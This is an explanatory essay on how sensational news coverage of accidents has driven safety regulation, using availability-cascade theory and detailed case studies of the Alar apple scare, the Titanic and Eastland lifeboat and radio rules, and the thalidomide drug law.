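# How sensational coverage of accidents has shaped technology safety rules, from the Titanic to AI

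## How coverage of an accident becomes a safety rule

Many technology safety rules followed accidents that the press covered heavily. Governments rewrote the rules on lifeboats after the Titanic sank in 1912, and in the 2020s legislators and companies have changed how driverless cars and chatbots operate after deaths and injuries that made national news. Reporters cover only a few accidents, though, and their choices affect which dangers the public and officials think are large. Psychologists, political scientists and lawyers who study the link between news and regulation disagree mostly about when heavy coverage corrects official neglect and when it produces rules that cost more than they save.

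An incident is an event in which a technology caused harm or behaved in a way its operators did not intend. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both can lead to safety rules through the same steps. Editors choose which events to cover and how much space to give them. The coverage alarms readers and viewers, and politicians, regulators or the company respond to that alarm with a rule, a recall or a withdrawal. Details are lost at every step, so the rule may fit the original event badly.

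Coverage is sensational when its volume or tone is out of proportion to the measured risk. A reporter can get every fact right and still produce a sensational story by giving a very rare danger the pictures and airtime that would suit a common one.

### Why some dangers feel common

People seldom have statistics at hand when they judge a risk, so they go by how easily an example comes to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works because common events are usually easy to remember, but it works less well for events that people know only from the news, such as plane crashes, which are memorable even though they are rare.

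The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein extended this idea from individuals to whole societies in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They describe an availability cascade, a belief that spreads because each repetition makes it seem more plausible and harder to doubt in public. Two processes drive it. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. A parent sees that the school has stopped serving a food and infers that the school knows of a danger, when it may only have copied the school next door. In a reputational cascade, people with private doubts keep quiet, or repeat what everyone else is saying, because they would lose approval by dissenting. Kuran and Sunstein point out that both behaviours can be sensible for the individual.

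Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, officials, journalists or companies who understand this process and use it, fixing public attention on a problem, and on one interpretation of it, in the hope of starting a cascade. Their motives may be selfish or generous. Environmental groups have drawn attention to toxic waste this way, and businesses publicise enormous damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein grant that such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-ignored problems.

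The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. Such an event can open a policy window, a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. A well-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers built beside a buried chemical dump. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was drafting a law on abandoned waste sites before the story became national news in 1978. Kuran and Sunstein judge the publicity crucial to the law's passage in 1980 as the Superfund statute, which provided $1.6 billion over five years. They add that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

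When an accident makes new rules easier to pass, lawmakers can also adopt measures that have little to do with it. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, and many people suspected a bomb. A White House commission proposed extra airport security within 45 days, and President Clinton signed most of its recommendations into law within another month. Kuran and Sunstein put the cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year. Federal investigators concluded in 2000 that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited. Kuran and Sunstein also saw a risk trade-off, in which a rule meant to reduce one harm creates another, because costlier and slower air travel pushes some people into cars, which are far more dangerous.

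Researchers have since tested parts of this theory statistically across many accidents, but a cascade is easier to follow in one case. Kuran and Sunstein's second example, a chemical on apples, is especially useful because a television programme took the place of an accident.

### What regulators already knew about Alar

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a growth regulator made by the Uniroyal Chemical Company. Growers sprayed it on apple trees to keep the fruit on the branch longer, help it redden evenly and make it store well. It did not kill pests, and the EPA noted in the Federal Register in May 1989 that many of its benefits concerned the crop's appearance. The concern was UDMH, a breakdown product that forms when processors heat apples to make juice or sauce. Washing and peeling do not remove the chemical, because it is in the flesh. Small children consume a lot of apple juice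 and sauce for their weight, and the agency estimated the UDMH intake of non-nursing infants at nearly nine times the national average.

Animal studies had linked daminozide or UDMH to tumours since the 1970s, and the EPA moved against the chemical three times. *As Bans Widen, U.S. Agencies Say Apples Pose Little Threat to Young* (Flax, 1989, in *Education Week*) reported that the agency dropped its first attempt, in the late 1970s, after officials met privately with Uniroyal. In 1985 the agency classified daminozide as a probable human carcinogen and drafted an order to cancel it. Its Scientific Advisory Panel then judged the animal studies too weak to support a numerical estimate of risk, so the agency backed off and made Uniroyal run better ones. Early results persuaded it to try again, and on 1 February 1989 it announced that it was beginning to take daminozide off the market, which it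 expected to take about 18 months. New York City's schools stopped ordering apples at that point, weeks before the television programme.

The agency based its risk estimate on those early results, and much of the later dispute was about how it applied results in mice to people. Uniroyal's laboratory gave mice UDMH in their drinking water. After a year at 80 parts per million, 11 of 53 males and 8 of 51 females had blood-vessel tumours, compared with none of the 88 untreated mice. The agency fitted a model to extrapolate from these high doses to the tiny ones in food, and got a potency of 0.88 per milligram of UDMH per kilogram of body weight per day. The average American's intake was about 0.000047 milligrams per kilogram per day. Multiplying the two gives about 41 extra cancers per million people over a 70-year lifetime. The body also turns a little daminozide into UDMH, which adds about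 8 more, for a total of 49.

That total was an upper bound, so the true risk could well have been lower. But the estimate would have been about three times as high if the EPA had used lung tumours in the same mice, which gave a potency of 2.9, or roughly 160 cancers per million. The EPA set them aside because that strain of mouse often develops lung tumours anyway.

### The broadcast of 26 February 1989

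The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental campaign group, had meanwhile written its own report on pesticides in children's food, *Intolerable Risk*. *Newsweek* reported the findings first, to little effect. Three weeks later the CBS programme *60 Minutes* covered them for an audience of about 40 million.

The *60 Minutes* segment on Alar opened on a red apple with a skull and crossbones. In the transcript, an appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1992), presenter Ed Bradley calls Alar "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". An NRDC lawyer, Janet Hathaway, said that one preschool child in about 4,000 would develop cancer over a lifetime from eight pesticides combined, some 250 times the level the EPA considered acceptable. John Moore, the EPA's acting head, agreed that the risk was unacceptable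 and that Alar should go. He added that the EPA's estimate of the risk was lower than NRDC's, and Bradley moved on to another guest. Much of the segment was about a different complaint, that the law was slow. Moore admitted that regulators would not have licensed Alar if it had been new, but said that once a chemical was on the market, the government had to show that its risk was unreasonable.

The same information had been public for weeks and had alarmed few people, so the wide difference in reaction seems to come from presentation and reach. The Los Angeles Times' *Alar Panic Shows Power of Media to Trigger Fear* (1994) called the subject a made-to-order media story because it involved apples, children and cancer. Coverage was also selective about the NRDC report's findings. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, an account sympathetic to the group, complains that the fuss over Alar buried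 the finding that some 3 million children regularly ate brain-damaging pesticides above the EPA's limits.

NRDC's strategy was repetition. Kuran and Sunstein quote a passage that describes the aim as reaching ordinary consumers through many outlets in a short time, until the story could "achieve a life of its own". The group's public relations firm, Fenton Communications, arranged for *60 Minutes* to break the findings, and the actress Meryl Streep testified before a Senate subcommittee as head of a group of concerned parents. NRDC closely fits the description of an availability entrepreneur, but that does not show that its information was wrong.

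The size of the error depends on which estimates are compared. NRDC's estimate of one child in 4,200 is about 240 per million; HuffPost gives about 250, compared with 45 for the EPA. According to SourceWatch's *Alar and apples*, Consumers Union, the product-testing organisation whose scientist appeared in the broadcast, estimated the risk at only about five per million from its own tests and told parents that apples were still good for their children.

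| Estimate | Who and what it covers | Cancers per million |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, February 1989 | Preschool children | 240–250 |
| EPA, February to May 1989 | General population, 70 years of exposure | 45–50 |
| EPA, March 1989 | Children, 18 more months of exposure | 9 |
| Consumers Union, 1989 | Based on its own product tests | about 5 |
| EPA's later figure, as Kuran and Sunstein give it | Exposed children | 4 |

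The NRDC and EPA risk estimates differed by a factor of about five, but one covered small children and the other covered everyone. Neither risk is large compared with everyday dangers such as smoking. Few news reports explained where the estimates came from or compared the risk with others. Sharon Friedman, a journalism scholar who studied the coverage, told the Los Angeles Times that the public needed both kinds of information to make a rational decision.

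### Empty shelves, and a withdrawal

School boards in Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and other cities took apples off the menu. Flax found that officials in Atlanta and Chicago did so without asking outside health experts, which roughly fits an informational cascade. Supermarkets cleared shelves, and one worried caller asked whether it was safer to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Matters got worse in March, when inspectors found cyanide in two grapes from Chile, leading many school kitchens to throw out imported fruit in the same weeks.

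The reputational half of Kuran and Sunstein's theory, in which doubters stay quiet because no official wants to look soft on children's health, fits Alar less well. Several officials loudly contradicted the alarm. In mid-March, three federal agencies issued a joint statement that apples posed no "imminent hazard" and urged schools to keep serving them. The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration assured a senator that an apple was safe for his grandchildren, and California's health director said that the school bans had created "a toxic bogeyman". Several districts kept their bans anyway. Kevin Gill, who ran support services for New York's schools, asked whether the EPA had been wrong in February or whether he had misunderstood it. The agency replied that its estimate stood and that another 18 months of apples added little to a lifetime's risk, which was consistent but hard to explain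 to a parent.

Apple purchases fell by 50 to 60 percent that spring by some estimates, according to HuffPost. The district court cited losses of perhaps $75 million for growers and others who depended on the apple trade. Kuran and Sunstein cited at least $125 million for Washington State over six months, and the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1989 News Events in Review*, more than $250 million nationwide. Some growers lost their homes. Most growers had probably not treated their apples, but shoppers could not tell treated apples from untreated ones. The EPA first estimated that growers treated about 5 percent of the crop and later, after admitting an undercount, 15 percent. The market recovered quickly, and 1990 was a record year for sales.

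In March a Uniroyal vice president refused to withdraw the chemical and called it "a truly remarkable product", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apples Safe, U.S. Says; to Return to L.A. School Menus*. In May the EPA formally proposed to cancel all food uses. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for food in June and offered to buy back existing stocks. In November the agency accepted the company's request for cancellation, according to EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989). Uniroyal's research director still maintained that the safety questions were unfounded, but he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Discredited Chemical Fading From Farm Scene* that even a victory at the EPA would not bring the product back to market because the customers had gone.

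The EPA already wanted Alar off the market before the broadcast, but the collapse in demand ended the chemical's use before the agency finished. Under the EPA's timetable, Alar would have been off the market by mid-1990. The coverage brought that forward by about a year, or by considerably more if the agency's third attempt to remove it had stalled as the first two did.

### Was it a false scare?

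Kuran and Sunstein list Alar among "costly availability errors". They argue that NRDC extrapolated from tentative results, that the EPA later cut its own estimate by more than half, and that a United Nations panel found the chemical not dangerous to people. They add that higher apple prices might lead children to eat less fruit, and that nobody knew whether Alar's substitutes were safer. The American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary* criticizes the mouse study itself, saying that 80 percent of the male mice died early because the dose was toxic. Some critics had no obvious stake in the matter. C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General, said that Alar had never posed a health hazard, and a senior scientist at the National Cancer Institute ranked the danger below that of a well-done hamburger.

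The journalist Elliott Negin rejected this account in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* (1996). He concedes that viewers confused a slow, cumulative risk with an immediate one. But he writes that the EPA had found Alar a probable human carcinogen and that later studies, including one by Uniroyal, confirmed the earlier evidence. He argues that food and chemical trade groups then ran a public relations campaign to portray the scare as a hoax. Of roughly eighty articles from 1995 and 1996 that commented on whether Alar was dangerous, he found that all but a handful treated the alarm as unfounded. Some repeated an industry claim, which the EPA had dismissed as "nonsense", that a child would need to eat hundreds of apples a day to be harmed. Negin also notes that the American Council on Science and Health took money from Uniroyal.

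His evidence is stronger on what newspapers printed than on why. The claim that a campaign caused the coverage comes largely from a newsletter editor who monitors the public relations industry and from NRDC's lawyer, neither of them neutral. Still, the pattern he found looks very like an availability cascade in the opposite direction, with "another Alar" becoming shorthand for a false alarm. Kuran and Sunstein's own account has similar errors. They write that NRDC predicted cancers "by age six", when Hathaway had said over a lifetime. They compare NRDC's estimate with an EPA figure of one in 111,000 (nine in a million), which was apparently the agency's estimate for only 18 more months of exposure. They also say the EPA joined "the alarmist bandwagon" but don't mention that it had classed the chemical as a probable carcinogen in 1985 and begun to remove it before the *60 Minutes* broadcast.

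Eleven of the growers, on behalf of about 4,700 in Washington State, sued CBS, NRDC and Fenton in November 1990 for disparaging their product, and lost. In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995), the Ninth Circuit upheld summary judgment for CBS because the growers had to show that particular statements were false and could not. They argued mainly that nobody had studied daminozide in humans, but the judges replied that animal tests are a legitimate way to assess human risk. The judges also refused the growers' request to let a jury consider the programme's overall message, partly out of concern for free speech.

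Both sides have read too much into this ruling. The court did not examine NRDC's arithmetic, and it explicitly set aside tone and proportion, which are what people object to when they call a broadcast sensational. By 1996 at least twelve states had passed laws against disparaging farm products. The panic therefore led both to a rule that removed a chemical and to laws that protected food producers from future coverage.

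People who call Alar a hoax and people who call it a vindication are both making claims about the size of a risk. Whether the charge is overreaction or neglect, it needs a risk estimate for a stated exposure from someone without a stake in the answer. Repeating the charge in the press doesn't prove it.

### Three questions for every case

A comparison of coverage with the measured risk has to use the same people and length of exposure for both, and it should judge whether the facts were right separately from whether the coverage conveyed the size of the risk. In the Alar case, the main factual claims survived a lawsuit, but the skull on the apple suggested poison, while the measured risk was a small increase in the chance of cancer decades later.

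Heavy coverage of an accident tends to come before investigators finish, so a rule written quickly is often based on a guess about the cause. The airport security measures adopted after TWA Flight 800, for example, did not address the cause that investigators found. Cancelling Alar did address the right cause, because the EPA had identified the chemical as a hazard years earlier.

The costs and benefits of a rule that follows a panic depend on what would have happened anyway. The EPA put the net social cost of cancelling Alar at between $18 million and $81 million, but it planned to cancel the chemical with or without a panic. The cost of the panic itself was the lost apple sales, and the benefit was roughly a year less exposure. If the agency's estimate of nine cancers per million children from 18 months of exposure held for all 22 million preschool children, ending exposure a year earlier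 would have prevented at most about 130 eventual cancers, and possibly far fewer.

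## The Titanic, 1912: lifeboats, radio and the Eastland

The Titanic, a liner of Britain's White Star Line, hit an iceberg late on 14 April 1912, on her first voyage, from Southampton to New York, and sank at 2.20 the next morning. About 1,500 of the 2,201 people aboard died. Her lifeboats had room for only 1,178, yet that was more than British law required. As with Alar, officials were already working on the relevant rule when the story broke, but one proposal before them would have let a ship like the Titanic sail with even fewer boats.

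### Lifeboats by the ton

In 1894 the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated British shipping, based the number of lifeboats a ship needed on its gross tonnage, a measure of its size, and not on the number of people aboard. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, reports that the top row of the Board's table covered every ship of "10,000 and upwards" tons. Such a ship needed 16 boats under davits (the cranes that lower them), with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. An emigrant ship also needed extra boats or rafts with three-quarters of that capacity, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet, or places for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each. The largest emigrant ship afloat in 1894 measured 12,952 tons, so the top row seemed high enough. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons and could lawfully carry 3,547 people, but the law required places in boats or rafts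 for little more than a quarter of them.

A House of Commons committee had recommended in 1887 that the law require passenger ships to carry enough boats and other gear to save everyone in moderate weather. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board of Trade's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had left the lifeboat table unchanged. He said that Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, and that newer ships were stronger, had radio and kept to agreed routes. He also argued that more than 16 boats would clutter the decks and need crew who had no other work, and that many owners already carried more than the minimum. Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in this but held that it did not justify the delay. Chalmers's weakest point was the safety record, because a few good decades are little evidence about the risk of a disaster that might happen once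 in a generation.

In November 1910 a member of Parliament asked about the boats on the Titanic's sister ship, the Olympic, and the government answered only that they exceeded the legal minimum. In February 1911 the government was asked whether the Board would consider revising the rules. Three days later the Board asked its own officials for new scales, and they all proposed large increases. The principal ship surveyor's scale would have given the Titanic places for about 2,490 people, enough for everyone aboard that April. The Board then consulted an advisory committee, which in July 1911 suggested exempting ships with radio and good watertight compartments from carrying extra boats. The inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee* calculated that the Titanic could have complied with that proposal with places for 830 people. The Board asked the committee to reconsider in a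 letter dated 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, though Mersey was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days earlier. A new rule was therefore coming, but it might well have required far too few boats for everyone aboard.

### "All saved"

The first coverage of the disaster was too reassuring. The Titanic sank before dawn on 15 April, but that afternoon the New York Evening Sun announced "All saved from Titanic after collision". The Molly Brown House Museum's *Extra! Extra!* includes this and several similar headlines. Click Americana's *RMS Titanic news* reproduces a report in Baltimore's Evening Sun that another steamer, the Virginian, was towing the liner to Halifax.

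Much of this optimism came from the shipping company. At the United States Senate hearings published as *"Titanic" Disaster* (1912), Maurice Farrell, managing news editor of the financial news agency Dow Jones, read out his agency's record of that day and testified that most of the news it published came from White Star's offices. At 8.35 in the morning the agency reported White Star officers' assurance that there was "no danger of loss of life". At 9.02 it quoted an official who called the ship unsinkable and expected "nothing but inconvenience" for the passengers. When a dispatch from Halifax reported that everyone had left in boats, Farrell's staff took it as confirmation.

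The Chicago American's *Unexplained Features of World's Greatest Steamship Disaster* (1912) reported on 16 April that professional wireless operators blamed amateurs for the false reports, saying there was no other way to account for them. White Star gave President Taft a similar explanation, according to the New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912). Both had reasons to blame amateurs, since the operators competed with them for use of the airwaves and the company had itself given out false assurances.

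Captain Haddock of the Olympic gave another explanation, according to newspaper reports collected in Titanic Officers' *Captain Herbert Haddock*. Someone had supposedly merged a question, "Are all Titanic passengers safe?", with an unrelated message about towing an oil tank to Halifax. Haddock said the question reached his ship at about 10.20 on the Monday morning, but White Star's officers had already given their first assurance at 8.00. Even if his clock was an hour or two ahead of New York's, the mix-up can explain the later headlines but not that assurance.

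Guglielmo Marconi, whose company employed the Titanic's operators, told the United States Senate Inquiry that he understood there had been slight interference near New York and practically none farther out. He blamed the late news on the Carpathia, the ship that rescued the survivors, whose radio he said was too weak to reach shore. Marconi had not been there, and he had a motive to play down interference because his company had long opposed regulation. Still, there is better evidence that the company made hopeful guesses, which news agencies repeated and took as confirmation of one another, than that amateurs caused mischief.

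The accusation against amateur radio operators also grew over time. According to a caption in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, amateur interference delayed the Titanic's distress signal. But in the first item in Farrell's record, a Marconi shore station passed the call to the Virginian, which turned towards the Titanic at once.

### The radio laws of 1912

Radio interference was a real problem, and the US government had been trying to regulate it for years. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, describes amateur, commercial and government stations jamming and insulting one another while companies and amateurs fought off every bill. In January 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship off Nantucket, and a radio call brought help for about 1,650 people. Congress responded in 1910 with a narrow law requiring larger passenger ships to carry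 a radio and one skilled operator. According to Howeth, the law apparently reassured the public, and the pressure for wider regulation eased.

A broader bill was before Congress by December 1911, though the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback doubted that it would pass. Two months before the Titanic sailed, Gernsback (1912) also proposed keeping amateurs off wavelengths between 200 and 1,000 metres, in an editorial in *Modern Electrics*. The Senate ratified an international radio treaty about two weeks before the disaster, and the White House had already arranged the meeting about radio that Taft held the day after the sinking. The disaster created an opportunity to enact a plan that already existed. The Herald reported that Taft and his officials expected company opposition to "crumple up before overwhelming public opinion". The Senate passed the bill before its own inquiry had reported on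 the disaster.

The historian Susan Douglas said in TVNewsCheck's *Titanic's Fate Sealed That of Broadcasting* that the disaster made it inevitable that people would treat the airwaves as common property. "Inevitable" may be too strong, because the government was already winning the argument by April 1912, though the earlier bills had all failed.

The United States Congress's *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912), which Taft signed on 13 August, made it an offence to run a station reaching across state lines without a federal licence. Operators needed licences too. Every station had to give distress calls absolute priority, and sending a false one could bring a fine of $2,500 or five years in prison. Private stations with no commercial purpose, which meant most amateurs, needed special permission to use wavelengths above 200 metres or more than one kilowatt of power. According to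 an amateurs' history, *The Wayback Machine: A History of Amateur Radio*, lawmakers chose the 200-metre limit because they thought a total ban too hard to enforce, and experts considered wavelengths below 250 metres useless except for local messages.

A less famous law dealt with unattended ship radios, which had cost lives. The Californian, a steamer stopped for the night by ice some miles from the Titanic, had one radio operator, and he had gone to bed before the first distress call. On 23 July Congress amended its 1910 act on ships' radio to require at least two skilled operators, one of them always on duty, on ships carrying 50 or more people on longer voyages. These ships also needed four hours of backup power and a working link between the radio room and the bridge.

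### Boats for everyone

White Star added lifeboats without waiting for new rules. It hurriedly put dozens of second-hand collapsible boats on the Olympic, but the ship's stokers did not trust them and walked off on 24 April. In a test of six boats, five stayed dry and the sixth had a tiny hole. Other crew then refused to sail with the replacement stokers, and the company cancelled the voyage. The Olympic left on 15 May with wooden boats. J. Bruce Ismay, president of White Star's parent company, told senators that the company's ships would never again carry more people than their lifeboats could hold. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* noted that several lines were already advertising such changes.

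Both inquiries recommended lifeboats for everyone. The British inquiry's *Recommendations* also called for an international conference, which met in London in late 1913. The resulting Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, signed in January 1914, required boat or raft places for all aboard and a continuous radio watch on larger passenger ships. It told captains to slow down or change course at night when ice was reported near their route. It also set up a North Atlantic ice patrol, which the United States ran and the main shipping nations helped pay for. The First World War prevented the convention from taking effect as planned, but several countries adopted parts of it, the patrol went ahead, and governments agreed on a successor in 1929.

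In the United States, the lifeboat requirements went into the Seamen's Act, which Senator Robert La Follette had promoted mainly to improve sailors' working conditions. President Wilson signed it in March 1915, and its lifeboat rules were due to take effect that November.

### The Eastland

On 24 July 1915 the steamer Eastland was loading at a dock in Chicago for the annual picnic of the Western Electric company. With about 2,500 passengers aboard, she leaned towards the river, and her crew righted her twice. The third time she kept tilting, water poured in through hatches and open portholes, and she rolled onto her side at the dock. The disaster killed 844 people, 841 of them passengers. More passengers died than on the Titanic, according to Lochbaum's *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?*.

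Three weeks before the Eastland capsized, its owners added three lifeboats and six rafts to the top deck, an extra 10 to 14 tons. In *Remembering the Eastland* (2015), Christensen, a retired Coast Guard captain, traces this decision back to the Titanic. In April 1912 the US Steamboat Inspection Service began basing lifeboat requirements on the number of passengers. The Eastland did not have enough places in its boats, so inspectors cut its passenger limit from 2,200 to 2,000 for the 1913 season. The owners feared that the Seamen's Act would cut the limit again, so they added boats early, which raised it to 2,570. The act was not yet in force and did not require the extra boats, but each one allowed the owners to sell more tickets because the passenger limit depended on boat places.

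A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes upwards through the centre of the ship's underwater part. When the ship leans, its underwater shape changes and the upward push moves towards the low side. If the centre of gravity is low enough, this push then acts further out than the weight and turns the ship upright. Extra weight high up raises the centre of gravity, which shortens the sideways distance between the two forces and weakens the turning effect. If the centre of gravity rises far enough, the same forces tip the ship over. Engineers measure the margin of stability as the metacentric height, which is how far the centre of gravity lies below the point where the line of the upward push crosses the ship's centreline during a small lean.

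Adding a weight *w* at a distance *d* above the centre of gravity of a ship of weight *W* raises that centre by *w* × *d* ÷ (*W* + *w*). On a hypothetical ship of 2,000 tons, 14 tons placed 25 feet above the centre of gravity raises it by about two inches. That would hardly matter on a ship with a margin of two feet, but it could be decisive on one with a margin of a few inches.

The transport historian George Hilton made the case against the lifeboat rules in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995). According to a review on the publisher's page, he argued that alterations and added boats and rafts made the *Eastland* so unstable that she rolled over. In December 1913, A. A. Schantz, vice president of a Great Lakes shipping company, had told a Senate committee that the Seamen's Act would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one on the lakes to capsize. His company had a financial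 interest in defeating the bill, but he was right about the danger.

The Shipyard Blog's *Did the Titanic Help Sink the Eastland?* replies that the lifeboats were only the last addition to a ship that was already unstable. During construction in 1903, the builders shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck without a new stability test. In July 1904 the ship nearly capsized with about 3,000 people aboard. More scares followed, and the owners once advertised a reward for anyone who could prove it was unsafe. Its ballast tanks had no gauges, and water in a half-full tank runs to the low side and makes a lean worse. In the spring of 1915, for reasons unrelated to the Titanic, the owners also laid between 30 and 60 tons of concrete over rotting decks.

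Both arguments can be true, because a small extra weight can capsize a ship that has almost no margin of stability. In the years after 1904 the Eastland had a licence for 2,800 passengers and leaned badly several times without capsizing, but in 1915 it capsized with about 2,500. That suggests the weight added in between mattered, though the crew's handling of the ballast mattered too. The new limit also allowed 570 more people than in 1913. At an average of 140 pounds, they would weigh about 40 tons, roughly three times as much as the new boats and rafts. No official finding settled the question, because a criminal investigation kept the federal board of inquiry from completing its report on the cause.

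Lochbaum calls such risk trade-offs "Eastland phenomena". He blames the international convention, but US inspection rules and the owners' anticipation of the Seamen's Act fit the dates better. The Steamboat Inspection Service counted lifeboats but had no authority to require stability tests. One of its supervising inspectors testified after the disaster that his staff could not have calculated a ship's metacentric height even if the government had ordered them to.

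Chicago soon required its own tests. On 5 August engineers moved 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each to one side of the steamer Christopher Columbus, which leaned 12 degrees and passed. The federal board recommended that naval architects approve ships' plans and later alterations. Congress tightened control over passenger limits in 1917, but the requirement to have plans approved took much longer to become law.

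### Causes and remedies

*Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering* (Mersey, 1912) blamed the loss of the Titanic on a collision with an iceberg "brought about by the excessive speed" of the ship. More lifeboats would not have prevented the collision, and they might have saved fewer people than they had room for. About 700 people survived, so more than 450 places in the boats went unused. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Abandoning Ship* found that the crew had no system for loading them. Both inquiries therefore recommended regular drills as well as more boats.

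| Measure | Problem it dealt with | Who identified the problem | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patrol, and lower speed or a new course near ice | The collision | British inquiry | Both continue |
| Boats for everyone, with drills | Deaths after the collision | Both inquiries | Still the basic international rule for passenger ships |
| Continuous radio watch | Distress calls that nobody heard | Both inquiries | Automatic equipment took over in the 1990s |
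| Radio licences and the 200-metre limit | Interference | Navy and industry before 1912, then the Senate | Licensing lasted, the limit did not |
| Official approval of ships' stability | Top-heavy ships | Federal board on the Eastland | Now a Coast Guard duty |

The 200-metre limit, the rule with the weakest link to the deaths, had an effect its drafters did not expect. It drastically cut the range of most amateur stations, and their owners organised to get round it. The experts who had dismissed short wavelengths were wrong. In November 1923 amateurs in Connecticut and France used wavelengths of about 100 metres to hold the first two-way amateur radio conversation across the Atlantic.

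## Thalidomide, 1962: a stalled drug bill becomes law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States, where regulators had not approved it for sale. Congress responded in October 1962 with a law whose main new rule required companies to prove that their drugs work, although thalidomide did work as a sedative. The bill had begun as an inquiry into drug prices and, like the radio law of 1912, was older than the disaster.

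### The price inquiry

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee and opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He complained that competition did little to hold prices down because doctors chose the drugs and patients paid for them. Wilkening (2019), in *The price of pills*, gives the example of Orinase, a diabetes pill that cost one cent to make and sold for 14 cents because its maker had set the price by comparison with insulin. For almost a decade, rival manufacturers charged the same $5.10 for 16 antibiotic tablets.

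The question of whether drugs worked came up in the argument about prices. A company could slightly alter an old drug, patent the variant and promote it to doctors as an advance. A drug company's former medical director told the hearings that the trouble with the industry was that "they market so many of their failures" (quoted by the economist Sam Peltzman in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, 1973). The 1938 law then in force required proof of safety but not of effectiveness. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act on an application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

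Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required proof of effectiveness and put the FDA in charge of prescription drug advertising. It would also have required a company to license its drug to competitors after three years for a fee of 8 percent, and allowed a patent on a variant of an old drug only if it worked better. The industry portrayed the bill as a communist attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association, which relied heavily on income from drug advertisements in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. The Kennedy administration withheld its support, and in June 1962 Kefauver's Senate opponents gutted the bill at a meeting he knew nothing about.

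### Kelsey's objections

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the drug in the 1950s, and it eventually went on sale in 46 countries. According to the medical review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, sellers advertised the drug as completely safe. Overdoses seemed almost impossible, and doctors prescribed it for morning sickness.

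The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. John Swann, the agency's historian, describes her objections in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. She thought the evidence resembled testimonials more than proper clinical trials, and it included no data on the effects of long-term use. She returned the application as incomplete within the 60 days, which kept it from taking effect automatically. Early in 1961 she read in a British medical journal that some patients on thalidomide had developed painful nerve damage. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, so she then asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but the agency backed her.

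Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she objected to the weak evidence in Merrell's application. Her objections delayed the drug long enough for doctors in Germany and Australia to make that link independently in late 1961. German sales stopped that November, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

A serious gap in American law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors as experiments, with very little supervision. Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Estimates of how many of those patients were pregnant range from 207 to more than 600. Swann counts about 17 affected births in the United States, roughly ten from Merrell's programme and seven from tablets parents had obtained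 abroad. In 2010 the New York Times put the number at about 40.

### "'Heroine' of FDA"

The story was in the American press months before it had any effect. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins who had seen affected children in Europe, described them to FDA doctors and then to Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a few reports, but interest faded. In July Kefauver's staff tipped off the Washington Post, and this time the story included Kelsey. Morton Mintz, who got the assignment, had never written about drugs. He recalled in Nieman Reports that his editor wanted someone with "a capacity for outrage".

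The Post ran the article on its front page on 15 July, under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". Its opening, which Mintz reprints in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, credits Kelsey with preventing the birth of "hundreds or indeed thousands of armless and legless children". That was a fair estimate, given the several thousand cases abroad. But Merrell had withdrawn its application four months earlier, so most of the danger to Americans had passed. The remaining danger was leftover tablets in medicine cabinets, which President Kennedy warned about at a press conference in August.

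Coverage spread quickly across the country and abroad. Seventeen days after Mintz's article, a Senate hearing led by Hubert Humphrey revealed how many tablets Merrell had given away. On 4 August the White House announced that Kelsey would receive the highest award for federal civilian service. Both houses of Congress passed the revived bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

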